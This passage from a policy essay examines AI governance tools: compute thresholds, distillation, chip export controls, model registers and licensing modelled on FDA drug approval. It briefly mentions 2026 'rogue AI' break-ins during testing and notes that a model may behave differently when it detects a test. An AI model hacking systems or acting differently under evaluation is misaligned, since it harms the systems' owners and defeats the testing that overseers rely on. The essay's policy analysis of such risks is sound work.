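| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |

That study measured how well models predict text, and its data end before the improvements of the last three years. The rate has probably been higher since then. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that it was about fourfold a year. At that rate, 10^26 would fall to about 6 × 10^24 in two years.

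On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave more direct evidence, saying that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited many recent gains to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A LessWrong commenter points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

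In 2023, the US government set a threshold higher than the training compute of any known model. Three years later, most of a leading developer's new models were still below it, though they could do far more than any model that existed in 2023. Officials could not easily have noticed this, because developers usually keep their training compute secret. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment had only outside analysts' estimates of which models exceeded California's threshold.

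McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. But whether an incident is reportable under the law also depends on factors such as death, injury or evidence of increased catastrophic risk, so a lower compute threshold might not have made this one reportable.

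### Whether to raise the threshold or lower it

Ball thought regulators faced two bad choices. They could keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, which would exempt smaller developers who soon reached the same capabilities with less compute. Or they could leave it fixed and end up supervising much of the industry as chips became cheaper.

A compute threshold meant to catch a fixed danger, such as a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, has to fall as training becomes more efficient. But if the law is meant to show officials the newest and least familiar models, the threshold has to rise as the largest training runs grow, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

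The two purposes underlie a current dispute. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times more. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that Sacks expects the change to burden smaller developers with costs and favour richer ones.

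Sacks and McCandlish could both be right about the compute. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so models of similar ability may differ tenfold or more in training compute. If so, no compute threshold will separate the more capable models from the less capable ones.

A revenue test can protect small companies whatever the compute threshold, and IT之家 describes Anthropic's recommendation as one for large developers. But revenue, like compute, is a proxy for risk. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks.

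### Compute after pretraining

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. Once people are using the model, the developer can also let it reason longer before it answers.

California's threshold counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The EU's covers the "cumulative" compute used for training, though Caputo doubts that these words stretch far enough to capture what makes reasoning models capable. Neither threshold counts the compute that people spend running a finished model, and that can matter a great deal. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a working attack on a piece of software, and the user can check each attempt automatically. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

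1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

The model's training compute is the same as before.

Some researchers want to limit a different quantity, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss should stay useful as a measure for longer than compute, because more efficient pretraining produces a lower loss. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

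### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The new model can gain expensively developed abilities for a small fraction of what they originally cost. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 reasoning model, to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests.

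If those examples averaged 10,000 tokens, a generous guess, one pass through them would take

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the ordinary model DeepSeek started from. Even the total was below 10^25 operations, so the improved model would have been below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

Legislators have tried to write rules for such models. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered some fine-tuned models, but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. DeepSeek's distillation cost far too little to fall under either rule. A much lower limit would cover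 it, but would also cover many harmless projects.

### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

*The governance misspecification problem* calls a legal rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. Such a rule can cover too much, too little, or both at once. Some mismatch is tolerable. "Speed Limit 55" is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", even though some slow driving is dangerous. The mismatch becomes a problem when technology changes and the proxy is no longer connected to the rule's purpose.

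The American government, for example, restricted supercomputer exports to keep the machines from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the controls began to hurt American exporters without keeping comparable machines from foreign buyers.

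The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000. By then engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so anyone could exceed the limit by buying enough machines that were below it. Even so, the government kept the MTOPS measure until 2006.

These officials changed the threshold six times, raising it more than 400-fold in total. Their mistake was to keep measuring single computers after such machines had stopped mattering. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by adjusting a compute threshold every year while developers get more of their models' abilities from distillation or longer reasoning.

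### Using a threshold as a filter

Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute is an imprecise measure of risk. They defend compute thresholds as a filter for choosing which models get a closer look, and they want a mechanism for updating them.

Suppose 1,000 new models appear in a year, five of them are dangerous, and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing every model would cost $1 billion. If only 40 models exceed a compute threshold, including four of the five dangerous ones, the regulator can test those 40 for $40 million.

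Two years later, the same threshold might still cover 40 models but include only two of the five dangerous ones. The regulator's records would look much the same, because nobody tests the other 960. Testing 20 of those at random would give only about a 6 percent chance of including any of the three dangerous models. Officials need a better basis for choosing which models to examine below the threshold, such as an unexpectedly high test score or a warning from a researcher. The Commission's power to designate models lets it act on such evidence.

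The Commission can also change the EU's threshold by delegated act, without a new law. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a frontier model, but legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Each year, the state's Department of Technology can recommend changes but not make them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that unless the legislature acts on those recommendations, the law will miss powerful new models while still covering older, inefficient ones.

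A filter is only as useful as the tests that follow it. SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure, which *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes as a way to collect evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. California may soon take that step. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and use.

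### Registering models

Officials could also ask developers directly, through the confidential register of frontier models that Hadfield first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. She connects the register to Scott's account of legibility.

A developer would disclose the model's size, training compute and data, the tests the developer had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. It would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent entries, but the model would not have to pass any test. The original proposal set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield says the threshold marked where the government's knowledge of models ended and was never an estimate of where danger begins. It should therefore rise as officials become familiar with larger models, unless the evidence they gather gives them reason to watch smaller ones.

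A register would have revealed Anthropic's compute figures much sooner. It could also show officials when the threshold is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, because they would see high test scores from models trained with little compute. A register restricted to models above the threshold would miss those models, so some developers below it would also need to submit at least brief entries.

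A stronger part of the scheme would require businesses that buy a model or its services to check that it was registered, much as employers check that a worker has the right to work. If the government suspended a model's registration, customers would have to stop using it. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch".

A registry with the power to suspend models differs less from licensing than it first appears. A licensing office must approve a model before release, while a registry would let the release go ahead and could stop it afterwards. The registry's default favours developers, and an overloaded office could not hold up every new model. But whoever controls the suspension power can still shut down a product across a whole country, so that power needs clear grounds and a quick appeal. Suspension would also do little about a model that people had already downloaded and were running privately.

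### Chip controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

Compute thresholds identify models, while chip controls try to stop certain people from getting the hardware to train or run them. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

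A year later the Commerce Department banned those chips too, and waived the usual 30-day wait before the new rule took effect. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The department corrected a misspecified rule fairly quickly by government standards, but it could not recall the chips already sold, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s.

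In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much more ambitious plan, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted the countries of the world into three tiers:

1. **The United States and 18 allies**, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could import chips almost without restriction.
2. **Most other countries** had national caps. These included Switzerland, Israel, India and several members of the European Union, among them Poland and Portugal.
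3. **China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes** could import practically none.

The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million units of processing performance, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, though Caputo describes it as a yearly limit. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap.

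Companies that met strict security requirements had larger allowances. A trusted company based in a middle-tier country could buy up to about 320,000 chips over the period. A trusted company from the top tier could build data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The rule also required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

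Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The Trump administration turned to deals with individual governments, beginning in the Gulf.

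The Diffusion Rule was the closest AI policy has come to a high-modernist plan, at least in form. A few officials reduced the differences among countries to three categories, measured computing power in a single unit, and set how vital chips would be distributed for three years. But they did not tell anyone what to do with the chips, and the people affected could oppose the rule. Nvidia attacked it publicly, foreign governments complained, and a new administration dropped it.

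Because the caps never took effect, nobody knows whether they would have worked. They might have reduced smuggling through third countries, or led those countries to buy from Chinese suppliers. The rule's fate is good evidence that opponents can stop such a plan in a democracy, but it is little evidence of whether the plan was wrong.

### What chip controls have and have not done

The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Nvidia was making millions of advanced AI chips in 2025, but Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year.

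Chip controls have not cut China off, however. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The width of that range shows how little officials can see of the trade they are trying to stop. Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad, and rules for the companies that rent out chips could help with that. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 would have placed duties on these providers. The laws that followed it in California and New York apply only to developers.

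The controls also haven't prevented Chinese developers from building strong models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a small amount, counting only the parameters active for each token. Some critics think scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. It may have, but by Ball's argument every developer has a reason to save compute, so the controls can't be the only cause of the gains.

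Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, offers another way around a shortage of chips. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A developer who does this benefits from chips in an American data centre without importing any. Companies can look for suspicious patterns of use and close the accounts, but limits on chip exports do not restrict access to a model's outputs.

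Controls also can't reach models that have already been published, because a developer that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, loses control of the copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied its export powers to two finished models, which is a much broader use of those powers than restricting hardware.

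The overall effect of chip controls is hard to judge because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to chips, and because American policy has kept changing. The Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, reversed itself that summer, and in December 2025 said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. The evidence suggests that chip controls can raise a rival's costs and slow it down, which may be very valuable if someone uses the time well, but they cannot guarantee to keep it from gaining a particular capability.

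### Brittle and adaptive features

The rules differ most in how officials would find out that a measure had stopped working, and whether they could then replace it.

| Choice | Brittle version | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of crossing a threshold | Officials treat models below it as safe | Crossing it leads to a capability test, and officials can also test models below it |
| Compute counted | Pretraining alone | All training, as in California, with separate attention to distillation and running time |
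| Source of the figures | Outside estimates of secret numbers | Confidential disclosure, as in Hadfield's register |
| Updating | Officials change the number and keep a dead unit, as with MTOPS | Officials can change the unit too |
| Protection for small developers | A high compute threshold has to provide it | A separate revenue test, with an exception for dangerous models |
| Limits on chips | National quotas fixed for years, as in the Diffusion Rule | Technical limits that officials revise when sellers design around them |

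## Designing a licence that can be revised

Officials use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine. Under licensing, they also decide whether the developer may release the model, so a flaw in their tests can lead them to approve a dangerous model or block a useful one.

### The 2023 proposal and its critics

Licensing entered the debate as the strictest of several options. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wanted governments to set safety standards for frontier models and require developers to register and report. They considered getting developers to follow the standards through voluntary certification, an agency that could fine offenders, or licences. They thought licences made sense only for the riskiest activities, where weaker measures looked inadequate, and feared that the burden of licensing 2023's models might outweigh the danger.

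Before releasing a model widely, a developer might have to show that it met the standards, much as a drug company does with a new drug. A developer might also need permission before training, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use a new model internally first. The United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and it registers and inspects laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. The break-ins of 2026 also support licensing before release, because they happened during tests, which a licence covering only release would not have governed.

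Salvador (2024) records in *Certified Safe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, endorsed licensing in testimony to the US Senate. Howard objected that a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology. Its members would be unelected, and newcomers would need its permission to catch up with established companies.

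In August 2023 Toner helped run two workshops on how licensing might work, and concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time. Toner and Fist give three reasons in *Regulating the AI Frontier*: nobody had agreed on a set of safety tests, government agencies had few people who understood frontier AI, and burdensome rules would tempt developers to build systems that fell outside them. They preferred to begin with registration and reporting, partly because running a register would build the expertise needed for stricter regulation.

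Those objections concern readiness, so they could be resolved with time. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue for approval in advance. Governments usually act after a catastrophe, as the United States did when it created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher, like Bostrom, think acting afterwards might be too late, at least if an AI system surpassed human intelligence. They also warn that agency procedure may be too slow for AI. Fast progress makes waiting dangerous, but it also makes fixed rules outdated, so a licensing law has to include a process for officials to revise it.

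### The two errors

An official who reviews a model can approve a dangerous one or refuse a safe one. Suppose approving a dangerous model costs society *L*, refusing a safe one costs *B*, and the model is dangerous with probability *p*. Approval is the better choice when

p × L < (1 − p) × B

If *L* is ten times *B*, the official should approve whenever *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. But an official who gets the full blame for a disaster and only a tenth of the blame for a lost benefit will approve only when *p* is below 1 in 101, or about 1 percent, and will refuse some models that society would be better off having.

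A regulator tends to be blamed more for a bad approval than for a bad refusal, because the victims of a bad approval can be identified, while people who would have gained from a refused product seldom hear of it. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 account of American drug regulation, quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Schmidt said Congress had held so many hearings to criticize approvals that the agency had not tried to count them, but the FDA could not find one hearing in its history about its failure to approve a drug.

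An AI agency might face different pressures. If it refused a leading company's model, the company would complain to Congress and the press, but hardly anyone would notice a start-up that never applied because it could not afford to. Harm from an approved model can also be hard to trace, for instance if a criminal used the model secretly. The agency could therefore be too strict with small developers and too lenient with large ones.

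### Drug approval after thalidomide

American drug law is a well-studied example of licensing a risky product. Under a 1938 law, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended the review. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, judged the application for the sedative thalidomide inadequate and kept the drug off the American market. Thalidomide caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, whose mothers took it early in pregnancy.

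But doctors were already giving thalidomide to Americans as an experimental drug, a use the law barely regulated. According to Seidman, about 1,200 doctors had received more than 2.5 million tablets, and about 20,000 patients took them. Ten babies had deformities as a result. The law had kept the drug off the market but failed to protect patients during testing, the stage that a development licence for AI would cover.

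In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA control over human trials and ended automatic approval. Applications became much longer. The company Parke-Davis submitted 73 pages for a cough medicine in 1948 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

The number of new drugs fell. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs containing a chemical that nobody had sold before:

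| Period | New chemical drugs a year in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39.0 |
| 1955–58 | 42.0 |
| 1959–62 | 43.5 |
| 1963–66 | 17.0 |
| 1967–70 | 15.3 |

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962. He related the number of new drugs to the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. This formula predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than actually appeared. He attributed the whole gap to the law and put its net cost to consumers at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. That figure left out any gain in safety.

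Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that the same gap would also reflect anything else that changed after 1962. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries. Thalidomide could have made doctors and companies more cautious without any new law, and companies might have adopted better safety tests on their own.

Those causes should also have affected Britain, where the rules were looser. Peltzman reports that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a fall of 54 percent relative to Britain. His formula implies a 66 percent fall for those later years. He thought the British comparison understated the law's effect, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and might drop a drug that could not win approval there. On either estimate, the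 law probably accounts for much of the decline.

The effect on patients depends on which drugs they went without. In 1973, the FDA told senators that Americans had every valuable drug that companies had adequately shown to be safe and effective. The following year, the head of its Bureau of Drugs retracted the agency's earlier statements. But one of the drugs Peltzman had listed as missing from the American market was practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it damaged some patients' eyes and other tissues.

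Reviewers eventually judged that 1,051 of 3,443 medicines introduced before 1962 were ineffective. But many of these combined older drugs, whereas Peltzman's estimate concerned new chemicals, few of which experts had rated useless. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a 2016 reply to Peltzman, argues that regulation also improves the evidence, because without the FDA to judge trials, companies that ran cheap, poor ones would drive out those that ran good ones. If so, doctors in an unregulated market would know much less about the extra drugs available to them.

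### Provisional approval and late follow-up

In 1992, under pressure from the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created a faster route called accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious illness based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a proxy such as tumour shrinkage that officials think is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

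In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, received a drug during the early period. About 80 percent took it for a use that later gained regular approval, and 17 percent for a use that companies later withdrew. Only 45 percent took it for a use in which trials showed that the drug lengthened life.

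Early access still added an estimated 76,000 years of life, 68 percent of them from three of the 90 approvals. A stricter agency would have spared many patients a useless drug, but it might also have delayed those three.

The follow-up was often late or weak. Naci and colleagues note that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs and found that for 61 percent of them, every confirmatory trial again used a surrogate, or proxy, as its main measure.

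A company that is already selling a drug has little reason to hurry the trials meant to confirm that it works. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that these confirmatory trials finished sooner when companies had begun them before approval. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require this early start. An AI agency could accept test scores as provisional evidence only if the developer had already begun a study of how people use the model. It could then let the licence lapse if the results did not arrive.

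Faster approval can still rest on strong evidence. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The makers of the first Covid vaccines had tested them on tens of thousands of volunteers, and governments had paid for factories before anyone knew the results.

### How AI models differ from drugs

A drug mostly harms the people who take it, and a patient with a fatal illness may reasonably accept a large risk. A dangerous AI model can harm people who never used it, so the customer's consent is not enough to justify the risk. Refusing to license a model may also do less harm than refusing to approve a drug, because users can often turn to a similar model, while a patient may have no other treatment.

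Tests are also less informative about rare failures. If a harmful event does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients without a single case rules out a side effect more common than 1 in 1,000, which is useful to a doctor. If an AI company runs 10,000 tests without a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. People who want to misuse a model will look for requests the testers did not try, and the model may behave differently if it detects a test.

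A pill stays the same after approval, but a developer may change an AI model every few weeks or connect it to new tools. Drug trials usually take years, and an AI model may be obsolete after one year. If something goes wrong, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers faster than pharmacists can clear a drug from their shelves, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

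Drug approval is therefore a useful guide to how officials respond to blame and what happens to promised follow-up, but less useful for deciding how to test AI systems. An AI agency would have to develop most of its own methods for gathering evidence.

### Trigger

A licensing law first has to define what needs a licence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a debate between people who would regulate models and people who would regulate their uses. Regulating models puts the burden on developers and leaves users freer, while regulating uses lets developers experiment but can be just as onerous. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers rules for domestic uses broadly feasible, but thinks traditional regulation is much less able to control development at the global frontier.

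Rules on how a model is used suit a hospital's diagnostic tool, because the hospital will apply for permission and knows its patients. They would not stop a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen, since he will not apply. Licensing the model itself makes most sense for dangers like the terrorist, and for harm that a model could do before anyone outside the company uses it.

The law could also license the company instead of each model. Inspectors would examine the company's security and testing once, and then only spot-check new versions. This suits a product that changes every few weeks, though a careful company can still build a dangerous model.

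Toner and Fist describe two ways to draw the boundary. Officials could set a narrow rule, such as a very high compute threshold, and add other models to it, or they could set a broad rule and let developers earn exemptions. The broad rule is safer when officials know little, because developers have to produce the evidence, but it creates far more paperwork.

Models clustering just outside the licensing boundary are a sign of a bad trigger. American financial institutions must report cash transactions above $10,000, and many people split larger sums to stay below that amount. Another sign is a serious incident involving a model that needed no licence. After each such incident, officials should ask whether a better trigger would have covered the model.

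### Published criteria

If the agency publishes what a model must achieve, developers can plan, courts can check a decision against the rule, and rivals can see whether a favoured company got special treatment. But developers may then train their models to pass the tests. To limit this, the agency can publish the standard and the kinds of test while keeping the questions secret and changing them often.

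Writing detailed criteria too early would lock immature methods into law. Toner and Fist suggest that developers first report the assessments they already run, and that officials gradually turn these into requirements. The agency would also learn which tests different companies find useful. But its criteria would depend heavily on company practice, so it should fund outside researchers to look for dangers that the companies do not test for.

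The criteria are failing if scores keep rising while serious incidents do not become rarer, or if the incidents involve abilities that no criterion covers.

### Time limit and silence

A deadline protects developers from endless review and gives the agency a reason to ask for enough staff. But reviewers who are running out of time may approve whatever applications remain. The agency can check for this by comparing later incidents among models it approved in the last days before a deadline with those among the other models it approved.

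The law must also specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Suppose developers submit 50 models a year and the agency can review 40. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, the backlog grows by ten models a year, and after three years a new applicant waits about nine months. If it counts as approval, ten models a year are released without review.

The 1938 drug law treated a regulator's silence as approval, so Kelsey had to keep finding the thalidomide application incomplete to block it, and the public's safety depended on one official's persistence. Treating silence as refusal is safer when a mistake could be catastrophic. A shortage of reviewers is also easier to notice under that rule, because a queue of angry companies builds up. If silence means approval, nobody may notice the shortage until an unread application leads to an accident.

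If the regulator does not respond to an application, the default outcome could depend on how dangerous the model is. For most models, the developer could make a limited release to a fixed number of identified customers. If the model had shown a specified dangerous ability, the application would be refused.

### Staged release

A developer could test a model on isolated computers, then offer it to a few vetted customers, and then to the public. It would publish the model's parameters last because that step is irreversible. Each stage limits the harm from a mistake and produces evidence for the next decision. Mark and Scher note that nuclear power has a similar division, with one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

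Staging works only if a bad result can stop a model from advancing. If every model moves forward on schedule whatever the testers find, the stages are a formality, as many confirmatory drug trials became. Stages also give little protection against a failure that would be catastrophic the first time it happened. The agency has to decide about that kind of danger before the stage at which the failure could occur, even though it will have less evidence.

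### Appeal

One reviewer's habits can shape a whole field. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official had been able to block cardiovascular drugs. The official distrusted whatever companies said and thought doctors already had enough drugs. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. A quick appeal to people outside the original team could have exposed the problem earlier.

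A right of appeal also partly answers Howard, since a board has much less power if a court can overturn its refusals. Appeals need to be quick because a model can lose most of its value during a long court case. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define a developer's entitlement to build a model, including when it begins, so that courts know what they are protecting. Judges would need access to secret evidence about dangerous abilities, perhaps with help from technical advisers who have security clearance.

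Outside researchers should be able to challenge approvals too. If only developers can appeal, the agency will face legal pressure only to approve. The appeal system is probably failing if it never reverses a decision, if it reverses so many that the first review looks arbitrary, or if only the largest companies use it.

### Monitoring after release

Some faults appear only when millions of people use a product. The FDA long relied on doctors to report bad reactions to drugs. But a busy doctor had to suspect the drug, admit that prescribing it might have been a mistake, and fill in a form. AI companies have similar reasons not to examine their own models too closely, so an agency needs its own access to records and a protected way for employees to report problems.

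In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, while a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and recommends changes. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners had failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, cite a count of more than 10,000 board recommendations, of which the authorities carried out over 80 percent.

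Separating investigation from licensing helps because officials who approved a product may not want to find that they were wrong. Investigators of AI incidents would need the legal right of entry that METR's staff lack. Monitoring is failing if officials usually learn of incidents from the press, or if reports pile up and no licence ever changes.

### Expiry and planned revision

A licence that lasts a year makes the developer test the model again with the tools and methods of attack that exist by then, but only if renewal requires new evidence. The agency should be able to act before the licence expires if it learns of a new danger.

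The rules also need a date for review. Governments have often promised such reviews but seldom carried them out. McCray and colleagues studied 32 American initiatives for re-examining existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. Only five combined a prior commitment to reconsider a policy with a serious effort to gather new evidence for that purpose. These five covered air pollution, aviation safety, drugs, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

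The researchers excluded over half of the initiatives because they could not confirm that these had happened or had changed anything substantial. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In other cases, officials studied a rule's effects or changed the rule, but not both. The highway safety agency published many evaluations of its rules, but the staff interviewed knew of none that had led to an adjustment. The search was informal, so five in 32 is not an estimate for all regulation, but the share among ordinary rules is probably lower because the researchers were looking for programmes of this kind.

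Air pollution regulation is the best example. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main standards every five years and funded research to inform those reviews. A committee of outside scientists checks the agency's summary of the evidence before policy officials decide whether to change a standard. For smoke and dust, officials first measured all suspended particles. Later they limited particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and then those smaller than 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones more strongly to disease. They could change what they measured as well as the limit, a change that took the officials in charge of supercomputer exports 15 years.

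Even this programme often missed its deadlines, and some reviews began only after lawsuits. McCray and colleagues suggest that agencies resist revision because officials fear that they will look indecisive, that companies will ignore a rule that might soon change, and that reviews will use up the budget for new rules. Companies may also prefer a poor but stable rule to one that upsets their plans. In the leading examples, Congress imposed the arrangement on the agencies. A legislature that wants an adaptive AI licence should therefore put the review date, the research money and the right to sue over a missed deadline into the original law.

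A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This presses legislators to review the evidence, but a deadlocked legislature could let the whole system lapse just as models became more dangerous. A safer version would let the compute thresholds and test lists expire while the power to license remained.

The European Union recently made a different kind of revision by postponing duties under its AI Act. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that employers use to choose job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most such systems, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A main reason was that companies needed technical standards to comply, and these were not ready.

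The postponement shows that legislators can change a large AI law before it does damage. But the duties had never applied, so officials had learned about their own readiness but not whether the duties work. The change also required new legislation, which is a slow way to correct a timetable. The original law could have tied the starting date to the publication of the standards, with a final deadline to stop anyone from delaying the standards forever.

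### Regulatory capture

Large companies had lobbied for the European delay, and outsiders could not easily tell how much their pressure mattered. A licensing agency would face the same suspicion every time it relaxed a rule. Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, because companies may know far more than the officials, who come to rely on their explanations. A company also has much more at stake in a particular rule than any one member of the public does.

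Capture can make a regulator stricter as well as more lenient, because large companies can afford rules that small ones cannot. After 1962, large American drug companies increased their advantage over smaller ones in developing new drugs. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* gives a recent example. Bluesky, a small competitor of the major platforms, stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required social media services to verify users' ages.

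Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should rarely write special rules for new technology, and should rely on general laws against fraud and negligence instead. General laws are harder for one industry to shape and do not go out of date as quickly. The argument is strong for most uses of AI. But those laws mainly compensate people after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

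Anderljung and colleagues list some defences against capture. An agency can consult a wide range of groups, use independent experts, move its staff between roles, and make officials wait before they take jobs with companies they regulated. In AI, a long wait would discourage some experts from joining the agency, because so many of the relevant experts work for a few companies. Higher public salaries, and a shorter wait for staff who did not rule on their new employer's models, would reduce the problem.

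People can accuse the same agency of both capture and excessive caution. In the 1970s the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told senators that industry put a thousand times more pressure on the FDA than consumer groups did, while industry complained that congressional hearings had frightened the agency into delay. If an AI licensing agency published its reasons for each decision, outsiders would have better evidence for judging such accusations. They could compare how long large and small applicants wait and how often each is refused for the same fault, and check whether officials who approved a company's models later went to work for it.

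## The US controls on frontier models in 2026 as a test case

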